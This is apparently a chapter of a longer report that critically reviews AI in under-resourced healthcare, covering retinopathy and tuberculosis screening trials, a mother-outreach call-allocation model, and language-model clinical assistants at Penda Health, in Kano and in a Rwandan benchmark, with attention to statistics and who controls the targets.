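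Pierson and colleagues estimated how the new score could change access to knee replacement. Guidelines require only that an X-ray show some damage, but in practice surgeons operate more often on patients with high grades. Black patients in the study had lower odds of knee surgery than others (odds ratio 0.78) and more than twice the odds of taking opioids. If surgeons selected patients with both severe pain and a severe grade, 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify. Replacing the grade with the model's score, while keeping the total number of knees counted as severe the same, would raise that share to 22%.

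The researchers call this part speculative. They did not observe how surgeons decide, and no trial had shown that the benefit of a knee replacement depends on how the X-ray looks. Surgery might spare some of the newly eligible patients years of pain and opioids, but others might have a major operation that does not help. Because the number of knees classed as severe stayed fixed, the new score would also move some patients out of the severe category, and the estimate does not include what would happen to them.

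### Who can change a target

Ghassemi and Mohamed contrast the two studies as examples of different values. In the first, designers used spending as a stand-in for need and discriminated against Black patients. In the second, researchers took underserved patients' own reports seriously and narrowed a gap. The contrast is useful, but it makes the two teams look further apart than they were. In both studies, academics reanalysed records, and two researchers worked on both, but the studies started from different targets.

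Patients had no say in either project. The knee study came closer to giving them one, because it tried to explain the pain they reported and treated the radiologist's grade as a measurement that might be wrong. Decolonial writers who object that medicine disregards people's knowledge of their own lives could count that as progress. But the patients only answered a questionnaire. They did not choose the research question, and they could not have redirected the work from surgery to, for example, safer jobs. The care-management study gave patients even less of a role, since researchers chose the new targets from what was in the hospital's records.

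Of the five stages that Chen and colleagues describe, both studies changed the outcome definition but not the problem selection. A company can replace a target without finding a new customer, dataset or disease, and the care-management software improved greatly when its makers did so. But a fairer care-management score helps only patients whose hospitals run such a programme, and a fairer reading of a knee X-ray helps only people who can get an X-ray and afford an operation.

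The gain also depends on adoption. In the care-management case, hospitals had bought the software, so the manufacturer controlled the target and a change in its product could reach many patients at once. Those patients would benefit without doing anything, but they would have no say if the company reversed the change. A hospital could reduce that risk by writing the target into its contract. Patients would gain some power if their representatives had to approve that clause or could demand an audit of who gets selected at each score.

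No single company could replace the existing grade with the knee model's score. Surgeons would have to trust a score that no one can fully explain over the grade they have used throughout their careers, and insurers would have to pay for the operations that followed. Pierson and colleagues suggest showing doctors the score as an aid, with a map of the parts of the image that influenced it, but they acknowledge that doctors may rely on such aids too much or too little.

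Even an institution that wants a better target may not have the data for one. According to slides about the knee study posted by the National Academies, every hospital's archive holds X-rays with the radiologist's interpretation, but X-rays linked to the patient's experience of pain are much harder to find. Pierson and colleagues could use pain as a target because a public research agency had paid, years earlier, for someone to ask thousands of people how much it hurt to straighten their knee. Hospitals that want to do the same would have to start asking their own patients about pain and keeping the answers.

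## Screening tools meant to reach people without specialists: trials and field studies

Many patients never get the X-ray or eye exam that a model would read. Some developers respond by building access-oriented interventions, which aim to bring care to people who would otherwise get it too late or not at all. Usually, software reads the image in place of a specialist, somewhere the patient already visits. A nurse photographs the eye or a technician X-rays the chest, the software grades the image within minutes, and the patient hears the result before going home.

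### The access chain

Five things must happen before a screening tool saves a patient's sight or life. The tool must reach a clinic she uses, someone there must screen her, and the software must read the image correctly. If it finds disease, she needs a referral she can act on, and then treatment.

Losses at these five links compound. Suppose 1,000 people have a disease and 80% of those who reach each link get through it. Then 328 receive treatment. Accuracy studies measure only the reading link. If the software there never missed a case, 410 people would receive treatment. If the software stayed the same but reach and treatment both rose to 90%, 415 would.

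### A randomised trial in Baltimore

Diabetic retinopathy often has no early symptoms, so American guidelines recommend regular eye exams for people with diabetes. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports ACCESS, a randomised trial of software that makes the diagnosis without a doctor checking it.

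The trial enrolled 164 patients aged 8 to 21 at two diabetes clinics run by Johns Hopkins, a large hospital and university system. About 35% were Black, and 47% had Medicaid. The researchers randomly assigned 81 patients to the AI exam, which took about ten minutes during their diabetes appointment. The other 83 got a referral to an eye-care provider, a scripted explanation of why the exam mattered and a handout on how to arrange one. Within six months, all 81 patients in the AI group had completed an exam, compared with 18 of the 82 controls the researchers could count (22%).

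The study's design almost guaranteed the 100% figure, because everyone who agreed to take part was already in the clinic. But a clinic that used the tool routinely would have the same advantage.

The trial's other main result is harder to interpret. The software flagged 25 patients, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye-care provider within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% of controls. But the flagged patients knew that a test had found a problem, while the controls knew only that they were due for a test. In total, 16 of the 81 patients in the screened group saw a provider, compared with 18 of the 82 controls. The software therefore did not increase the number of patients who saw a provider, though it did change which patients went.

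That change was probably worthwhile. A retina specialist who reviewed the AI group's images estimated that the software had missed no disease and had wrongly flagged about 21% of the healthy patients. This implies that about 10 of the 25 flagged patients had the disease, so at least six of the 16 visits followed false alarms. None of the 18 controls who had an exam had the disease. If the two groups were alike, about 10 controls also had it and were still undiagnosed six months later.

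Nine of the 25 flagged patients did not go to the eye doctor. They were more likely than the others to be Black and to have Medicaid, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

### Screening rates across a health system

In *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*, Huang, Channa and colleagues (2024) studied the same tool in adults. Johns Hopkins began installing it in some of its primary care clinics in 2020. The researchers compared the share of adults with diabetes who had an eye exam of either kind in 2019 and in 2021. They included all such patients at its clinics, more than 17,000 a year.

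| Patients who had an eye exam | AI clinics, 2019 | AI clinics, 2021 | Other clinics, 2019 | Other clinics, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46.1% | 54.5% | 40.4% | 40.3% |
| Black | 45.5% | 57.4% | 40.9% | 39.7% |
| White | 45.7% | 51.0% | 40.5% | 40.4% |
| On Medicaid | 30.2% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 31.6% |
| In the most deprived quarter of areas | 45.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% | 38.4% |
| Preferred language not English | 45.5% | 47.7% | 37.1% | 37.5% |

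After adjustment for patient differences, the change at the AI clinics was 7.6 percentage points better than at the others (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 10.1). The AI clinics served poorer people, whose average income was about $63,400 in 2021, compared with $98,000 at the other clinics, so in this case the technology did not go to the richest patients first.

Whether gaps narrowed depends on which groups are compared, although Huang and colleagues emphasise the narrowing. The gap between Asian and Black patients fell from 15.6 points to 3.5. There was almost no gap between white and Black patients in 2019, but by 2021 Black patients were 6.4 points ahead. Speakers of other languages seem to have gained little, but the AI clinics saw only about 120 of them, and the confidence interval for their change runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 15.

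No one randomised the clinics, and managers who adopted the tool early may have promoted eye exams in other ways too. More than 45% of patients at the AI clinics still had no exam in 2021. The study also didn't count how many people with a positive result then saw an eye doctor.

Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) describes a study of 3,745 adults, of whom 393 came to the system's eye institute through the AI tool and 3,352 through a referral from their primary care provider. African American patients made up 64.9% of the AI group and 44.4% of the primary care group. Because the clinics with the tool already had a higher proportion of Black patients, this difference isn't evidence that the tool made a referral more likely for them, although the hospital's announcement treats it as such.

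The adjusted analysis is better evidence. The journal article *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (2026) adjusts for social and clinical differences and still finds more eye care visits among at-risk patients whose clinics used the tool. Johns Hopkins Medicine calls the findings exploratory. It also describes all 3,745 patients as having visited the eye institute, but according to the article's abstract they were referred there. The difference matters because the study measures whether patients attend. Only 0.8% of the AI group, about three people, had Medicaid, so the study can't show what happened to the poorest patients.

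Patients did not choose this problem. Michael Abramoff, an eye doctor and computer scientist, spent years developing the software. He is an investor in and director of Digital Diagnostics, which makes it, and co-wrote all three Hopkins studies. American health plans are also rated on how many of their diabetic members get a yearly eye exam, and Huang and colleagues point out that the tool could raise a hospital's ratings and payments. The hospital gets that credit whether or not the patients it screens are then treated.

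Most Americans with diabetes have not been screened with such a tool. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, a review, cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had AI-based screening between 2019 and 2023. Clinics that serve rural, low-income and racially minoritised communities are slower to adopt it, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. Hopkins is a wealthy institution that treats poor patients, and its results may not carry over to clinics that are poor themselves. *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI* (Diaz, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial in such clinics. Some of its authors work for Eyenuk, another toolmaker.

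### Whether an instant result brings people to the eye doctor

Supporters of these tools expect people to act on a result they hear on the spot. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) pooled six studies from the United States, Rwanda, Thailand and China. Patients in the AI groups were 1.89 times as likely to attend their follow-up appointment as those in the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03).

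The individual results varied widely, partly because the studies tested different things. Some clinics also phoned patients to book the appointment or sent text reminders, which would help with or without AI. In two studies, including ACCESS, clinics referred everyone in the comparison group for an eye exam without screening them first, and the effects were largest in these two.

The Rwandan trial, by Mathenge and colleagues, tested whether faster results made patients more likely to attend a referral. It included 275 adults whose eye disease needed a referral, according to the software. They were randomly assigned to hear this immediately or to wait three to five days for a person to grade the images. Of those who heard immediately, 51.5% attended, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. This is a modest gain, and the lower end of the confidence interval corresponds to no effect.

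Rahmati, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, mark the Rwandan trial down for a drop-out rate of 60.4%. This appears to be a mistake, because 60.4% is the share of the comparison group who did not attend, the outcome the trial was designed to measure. Leigh and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as low.

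Leigh and colleagues acknowledge that a trained person at the clinic could also give an immediate result. The argument for software is that such people are scarce. But almost half of the Rwandan patients who got an immediate result never reached the eye clinic, and more accurate software would not have changed that.

### Google's tool in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists when Google took its retinal screening software there. The health ministry wanted to screen 60% of diabetic patients every year. Nurses were already photographing patients' eyes and sending the images to specialists, who could take ten weeks to reply. The software could in principle return a result in ten minutes.

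For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system. They found that the model required better images than clinics with few resources could supply. Its developers had designed it to reject poor images instead of guessing. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images.

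Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse thought the eye looked healthy. The tool was supposed to spare patients this trip, which is hard for someone without a car or paid leave. The software also needed the internet. One nurse described patients who had waited since 6 a.m. at a clinic where the slow connection allowed only ten screenings in the first two hours.

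In response, the researchers changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed the ungradable images and the patient's records before anyone had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The nurses' complaints influenced the design, but Google's team still decided what to do about them.

Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, found the tool accurate in a test on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, funded by Google and a Bangkok hospital. It caught 91.4% of cases that threatened sight, while the regional specialists who checked the same images caught 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the patients without such disease. The programme referred 31.5% of all patients, including those with ungradable images or poor eyesight as well as those with diabetic eye disease.

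A later Thai study used the software and human graders in alternate weeks. Leigh and colleagues report that 89.1% of patients referred in the AI weeks attended their appointment. For the comparison weeks, they give 70.9% in one place and 77.3% in another, and describe the difference between 89.1% and 77.3% as not statistically significant. The AI group also got automatic text reminders. The review lists 58.3% of the study's images as ungradable, so image quality was still a serious problem.

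Google owns the diabetic retinopathy model and is expanding its use through local companies. Forus Health and AuroLab will seek approvals in India, and Google licenses the technology to Perceptra in Thailand. Together they aim to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years, about 1 million of them in Thailand. The software had already screened more than 600,000 patients in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu through a partnership with Aravind Eye Hospitals, according to *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*.

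The Thai state has some say because it set the screening goal and its Department of Medical Services is sponsoring a further study, the Ministry of Public Health's *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand*. According to Veeva's trial listing, the study plans to enroll 34,500 participants and compare AI with manual screening. With its own comparison, the ministry would be in a better position to turn down a supplier than if it had only the supplier's figures.

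### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis in South Africa

Software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis addresses a similar shortage, since rural clinics seldom have a radiologist. The program scores each X-ray, and people who score above a threshold give sputum for a laboratory test. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended such software as an alternative to human readers when screening people aged 15 or over for tuberculosis.

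That year, *npj Digital Medicine* published a study by Jana Fehr and colleagues of 9,914 people in rural KwaZulu-Natal, a South African province where HIV is common. Staff at a mobile health camp X-rayed them, and a Dutch program called CAD4TB scored the images. People gave sputum if they had symptoms or if their score was above 25, a low threshold the team chose to find as many cases as possible.

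The laboratory confirmed tuberculosis in 99 people, or 1%. Of these, 78 had no symptoms, so a nurse who asked only about coughs and fevers would have missed them. A radiologist who did not know the laboratory results judged 19 of the 99 X-rays normal. The software caught as many of the confirmed cases as the radiologist but raised more false alarms. A newer version roughly matched the radiologist on both. The software's performance did not depend on whether people had HIV.

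The study could not establish how many cases the whole procedure missed, because people with a low score and no symptoms never gave sputum. The low threshold also led to false alarms, each of which used up a laboratory test.

Control over the threshold is also a form of power. A foreign company owned the software, but the South African team set the threshold and could weigh missed cases against the capacity of its own laboratory. The Thai nurses had no such control over the image-quality cut-off. A local health service that cannot afford to build a model can still insist on the right to set its threshold.

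A later and much larger South African programme, which includes AI-read chest X-rays, had covered more than 450,000 people through 33 mobile clinics by December 2024, according to Stop TB Partnership figures reported in Gavi's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* (2026). Mobile clinics bring screening to people, which software in a fixed clinic cannot do. The coverage figure doesn't show how many people had tuberculosis, started treatment or finished it.

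Tuberculosis fits the power-shifting argument better than eye disease does, because it mainly affects poor people and is a major cause of death in the region where the tool was used. However, health authorities and researchers chose the problem. Villagers could accept or decline an X-ray but had no say in which disease the van screened for. The article that Gavi republished also warns about using such programmes to measure need. Patients in remote places with poor records may hardly appear in the data, so a map of detected disease can partly reflect who could get to a clinic.

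### Choosing which mothers to phone

Some models are used to decide who gets a service that depends on scarce staff. ARMMAN, a non-profit in Mumbai, sends free recorded health messages to the phones of pregnant women and new mothers. Many women stop listening, and a live call from a health worker can bring some of them back, but the staff have time to call only a small fraction each week.

Calling the women most likely to drop out can waste calls. In an invented example, Asha has a 90% chance of listening next week without a call, Bina 40% and Chitra 5%. With a call, their chances are 92%, 65% and 8%. Chitra is the most likely to drop out, but a call raises her chance of listening by only 3 percentage points, compared with 25 for Bina.

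ARMMAN's partners at Google and several universities treated this as a *restless multi-armed bandit*, a mathematical problem about dividing limited attention among many cases that keep changing whether or not anyone attends to them. The system groups women with similar listening histories to estimate how each would behave with and without a call. It then gives each woman a score, the Whittle index. The index is the hypothetical reward for not calling her that would make calling and not calling equally good in the long run. Staff phone the women with the highest scores, for whom a call is expected to be most valuable.

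In a 2022 paper, Aditya Mate and colleagues tested the system on 23,003 women over seven weeks. In one group the model selected which women to call, in another the calls followed a fixed rotation, and a third group got no extra calls. Drops in engagement were about 30% smaller in the model's group than in the other groups. ARMMAN then adopted the system under the name SAHELI, and by 2023 had used it for about 100,000 women. In a preliminary study from 2024, Arpan Dasgupta and colleagues found that women who listened more because of these calls knew more about health in pregnancy and infancy.

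This is good evidence that the model allocates calls well, as measured by listening to the messages, but it does not yet show that fewer mothers or babies die. The messages can tell a woman to go to a clinic if she bleeds, but she still has to get there, and the clinic has to have blood for transfusions.

Of the projects described here, this one started closest to the people it serves, because a local organisation had the problem before researchers arrived with a method. ARMMAN can also stop using the system and return to a rotation. The mothers, however, chose neither the problem nor the target. Under that target, a woman like Chitra, who may share a phone with her husband or have no time to herself, could stay at the bottom of the list every week because the model predicts that a call would achieve little. A fixed rotation would eventually get to her. ARMMAN could reserve some calls for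 women in her position, though this would reduce total listening. Equity weights make this kind of trade-off explicit.

### Screening where there are too few doctors

The most common objection to these screening tools is that finding a disease helps little when no one can treat it. This could be a serious problem in Thailand. If the country screened 60% of its 4.5 million diabetic patients every year and referred 31.5% of those screened, there would be about 850,000 referrals a year, or 4,250 for each of its 200 retina specialists. General eye doctors could see many of these patients, and many would not need treatment. Even so, a programme that succeeded at the first four links could fail at the last one, leaving people with a frightening diagnosis and a very long wait.

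The objection is stronger for some diseases than others. Ordinary clinics can treat most tuberculosis with several months of pills, and treatment also protects the patient's family from infection. Advanced diabetic eye disease needs laser treatment or injections from a specialist. The same improvement in screening therefore does more good for tuberculosis than for diabetic eye disease, unless the tuberculosis drugs run out.

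Screening tools can also free up existing doctors' time. In ACCESS, guidelines would have sent all 81 patients in the AI group to an eye-care provider, and the software cleared 56 of them. The Thai specialists could spend less time reading photographs of healthy eyes. This helps only if dealing with false alarms and rejected images doesn't take up the time saved.

Defenders also reply that screening reveals unmet need. South Africa's public system has no eye screening in primary care, according to *Screening for diabetic retinopathy at a health centre in South Africa*. When researchers screened 120 people with diabetes at a health centre in Tshwane in 2022, the software detected diabetic retinopathy in 23.3% of them and an optometrist in 15.8%. The researchers referred 79 of the 120 to an ophthalmologist for some kind of eye problem. Before the screening, those 79 people were not on any waiting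 list, so a health department could leave them out of its planning.

The reply is sound but incomplete, because a number leads to more eye surgeons being trained only if someone with a budget sees it and has a reason to act. Patients rarely have a way to make that person act. The choice of number also matters. Google's partners have promised 6 million screenings, and the South African mobile clinics report the number of people covered. A funder could deliver fully on either measure without anyone receiving treatment. A health ministry negotiating such a programme could ask for a target for patients treated, and for the money to meet it.

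## Language-model assistants in under-resourced clinics: trials and benchmarks

Screening tools check for one disease at a time, but most people who come to a clinic have a fever, a cough or a pain that nobody has diagnosed yet. In much of Africa, the person who sees them is not a doctor. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In Kenya, clinical officers provide much of the care. They study for three years, complete a one-year internship and then often decide difficult cases with no senior colleague to ask. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, might stand in for that colleague because it can comment on almost any case described to it in writing.

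### The traffic lights at Penda Health

Penda Health is a social enterprise with 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, most of them in low- and middle-income neighbourhoods. Kakraba and colleagues criticise its assistant, AI Consult, for giving Kenya's health system no ownership of the model behind it.

AI Consult checks a clinician's notes while the patient is still there. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in a key part of the electronic record (the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines), the software sends the notes so far to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The instructions that go with them describe Penda's clinics, summarise the relevant guidelines and give examples of problems of different severity. The model returns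 a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

- Green appears as a tick and means that the model found no problem.
- Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red opens a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

The clinician can leave a decision unchanged even after a red alert. If they do change it, the model checks the notes again.

Penda's staff made many of the decisions about how the tool works. An earlier version gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits, so Penda made the new version automatic. Staff decided that missing vital signs should trigger a red alert, and they relaxed the rule for incomplete patient histories because it had triggered too many red alerts. They also built the tool so that another company's model could replace GPT-4o. Penda therefore has some power over its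 supplier without owning the model, much as the South African tuberculosis team had when it set its own threshold, but Penda's patients have no similar control.

### The 2025 study of recorded errors

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits across both groups. To count errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After a month of familiarisation, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it.

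The tool did not achieve this by itself. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, and the confidence interval included zero. Clinicians with the tool left about as many red alerts unresolved as clinicians without it, for whom the model ran in the background without showing its alerts. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool, compared with 40% among those without it.

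The campaign also used the model's output to measure staff performance, which gave clinicians a reason to seek good assessments from the model as well as treat the patient. Some clinicians did not think the model should have that authority. In a survey that was favourable overall, clinicians asked for the model to follow Kenyan guidelines more closely and take more account of the drugs that local clinics stock.

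OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians who rated the visits, and helped analyze and report the results. The raters did not know which group each visit came from, which protects against some of the resulting bias. The ratings were also noisy. When two physicians judged the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error scored 0.22, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

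Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, but only about 39% answered. Among those whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance.

### The 2026 trial of what happened to patients

Agweyu and colleagues tested AI Consult's effect on patients' health. The Gates Foundation, which also backs AI in African clinics through Horizon1000, a programme with OpenAI, paid for the trial. PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored it, according to the University of Birmingham press release *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The lead researcher works at a Kenyan research institute in Nairobi, and the team included staff from Penda and PATH but not from OpenAI. The team was still not disinterested. Bilal Mateen, a senior author and PATH's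 chief AI officer, said in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that he wants to take the tool to other countries.

In this cluster-randomised trial, researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Each officer's patients formed one cluster. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needing emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research staff phoned the patients, and Kenyan family physicians who did not know which group each patient was in decided which cases counted as treatment failure.

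Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). Adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Failures were rare enough for the odds ratio to be close to a ratio of risks, so the adjusted result suggests about 23% fewer failures with the tool, or five fewer per 1,000 patients, but is compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more.

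Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The result makes a benefit that large unlikely, but a smaller one remains possible. Mateen told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. The trial also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. Each group had only about 100 failures, so a few more among the missing patients could have shifted the estimate.

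Other results were clearer. A panel of Kenyan physicians read the notes of 2,000 visits. The odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. But there was no detectable improvement in the correct use of antibiotics or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or childhood malnutrition.

The model cost US$0.04 per patient, which covers OpenAI's charge for processing the text but not the record system, the technical staff or any coaching. Spending on antibiotics was US$0.15 lower per patient in the AI group.

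The physicians attributed no serious harm to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that AI Consult was outside its authority, so it would be largely up to Penda to detect such harms in routine use.

### How the raw and adjusted figures can disagree

Clinicians without AI Consult did slightly better in the raw figures, but those with it did better in the adjusted figure. A hypothetical example with two clinics shows how both results can be correct.

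| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 32 of 800 (4%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Clinic B | 2 of 200 (1%) | 10 of 800 (1.25%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,000 (3.4%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |

The tool reduces treatment failures by a fifth in each clinic. It looks harmful in the total because most patients in the AI group went to clinic A, where treatment fails more often with or without the tool. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjustment avoids the problem by comparing patients within the same clinic where possible.

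Something similar probably happened at Penda, although Agweyu and colleagues do not discuss the reversal. The two groups were spread very unevenly across clinics. At Zimmerman, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the tool would look worse in the raw comparison. Differences between individual clinicians could have the same effect.

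The adjusted figure, which comes from the trial's main analysis, is the better guide, but it depends on a statistical model fitted to fewer than 200 failures. The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, though each was very uncertain. Michigan Public's report of "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" could mislead readers, even with its warning that the decrease was not statistically significant, because the AI group had slightly more failures than the comparison group.

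### Why fewer recorded errors need not mean fewer failures

Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better even if the clinician makes a mistake, such as prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold. The published results of the 2025 study imply that reviewers found a treatment error in roughly 57% of visits without the tool, yet only 4.3% of the patients who answered the phone said they were not feeling better.

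The errors that matter most are rare, and 14 days may be too short to notice them. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The alert may have changed his life, but a few such cases among thousands of coughs and fevers would barely change an average.

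Good advice also has no effect if clinicians do not act on it. In the 2026 trial, the expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them fully or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice completely in about 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The panel judged clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it to be justified only 28% of the time. Unlike in 2025, the researchers added no incentives to use the tool. One safety report from the earlier study described an infant with low oxygen who died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the pop-ups did not yet appear reliably.

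In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicines. Patients who expect an antibiotic and don't get one may look for one elsewhere. A tool that prevented unnecessary prescriptions could therefore make care look worse by increasing the number of patients who seem dissatisfied.

Part of the improvement may also have been in the notes and not in the care. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and in the 2026 trial they could copy its suggestions into the record. A reviewer who reads that a child's breathing was normal cannot know whether anyone listened to the child's chest. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the general problem that researchers can trace an outcome such as the quality of a plan to the model more easily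 than an outcome such as death, which matters more but has many other causes.

### A second examination of the same patients in Nigeria

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, found a way to check the notes against the patients themselves. They studied two private clinics in Kano, northern Nigeria. EHA Clinics runs both and employs one of the researchers. The Gates Foundation and the World Bank funded the study.

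Each patient first saw a community health extension worker. These workers have a three-year diploma and may be the main source of care in understaffed public clinics. The worker wrote a plan, received comments on it from a language model and then revised it. A physician then examined the same patient from the beginning and provided the actual treatment. Later the physician rated both versions of the worker's plan without being told which was the revision. Research staff also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

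The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after using the tool, and said in 95% of cases that it had helped them to provide better care. But the physicians who had examined the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions reduced this by only about one percentage point, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans left out a needed medicine slightly less often but included more useless tests.

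The laboratory results were mixed too. The model's advice led workers to drop 31 malaria tests. Thirty would have been negative, so dropping them saved money, but one would have been positive. The advice also led workers to add 27 anaemia tests, of which one was positive. A random 27 of the patients tested for anaemia would have included about three cases, though these numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

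Abaluck and colleagues then asked academic physicians to judge the plans for 59 patients using only the written record. The team had chosen these patients because the on-site physicians had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans. The table gives the change from the original plan to the revised one, in percentage points.

| Problem with the plan | Academic physicians who read the notes | Physicians who examined the patient |
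|---|---|---|
| Any error | −15.8 | −3.6 (not significant) |
| Risk of short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 (not significant) |
| Risk of long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 (not significant) |

This is a reason for caution about the 2025 Penda result, which also came from physicians who only read notes, but it does not prove that the reviewers in either study were wrong. Most of the disagreement in Kano seemed to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more care. The academics may have better understood the long-term danger. The on-site physicians may have known that a particular patient had come about something else and would not take the pills.

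The on-site physicians were also an imperfect standard, since they failed to order a test for most patients with anaemia. The study was somewhat artificial too, because the workers knew their plans would not be used, and they would normally have referred 77% of the patients to a physician.

The Kano study tested how well health workers, who make the final decision, reject a model's bad advice. Developers often cite this human check as a safeguard. The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% of them would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Workers followed a third of the suggestions, and of those, 58% brought the plan closer and 35% moved it further away. They were only slightly better than chance at picking out useful advice, which is not surprising, because workers who could reliably tell good advice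 from bad would need it less.

### Written tests in Rwanda and Kenya

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models, give much more impressive results than trials. Most medical benchmarks use exam questions from rich countries. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) presents one built from questions that Rwandan community health workers would want to ask. Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan technology company, developed the software and worked with PATH and Rwandan health officials.

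In four districts, 101 community health workers recorded questions in Kinyarwanda about the kinds of patients they see. Nurses accepted 5,609 of them. Five language models and a group of local general practitioners and nurses answered the questions, and senior Rwandan doctors graded a random sample of 524 on 11 criteria, from accuracy to understanding of the local context. The best models, Google's Gemini-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, averaged about 4.5 out of 5. Gemini-2 scored 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners on average. The clinicians lost marks mainly for leaving out important information, partly because they wrote short answers.

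Four of the models did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda, by an average of 0.15 points. The fifth, a specialised medical model called Meditron-70B, produced unusable text. Answers in Kinyarwanda also cost about a quarter more, at US$0.0044 each compared with US$0.0035 in English, because companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and their software splits Kinyarwanda into more tokens than English. Both amounts are tiny compared with the US$5.43 cost of a general practitioner's answer, but Rwandans still pay more to use their own language because of a design decision they had no part in.

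Frontline workers had more influence in this project than in most, because they supplied the questions. They received smartphones and travel costs but no pay for their time, while the nurses, translators and doctors earned a fee for each item. The full dataset now belongs to the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, a state body. Researchers who want it must offer Rwanda "fair value exchange", which gives the state, but not the health workers, a bargaining position.

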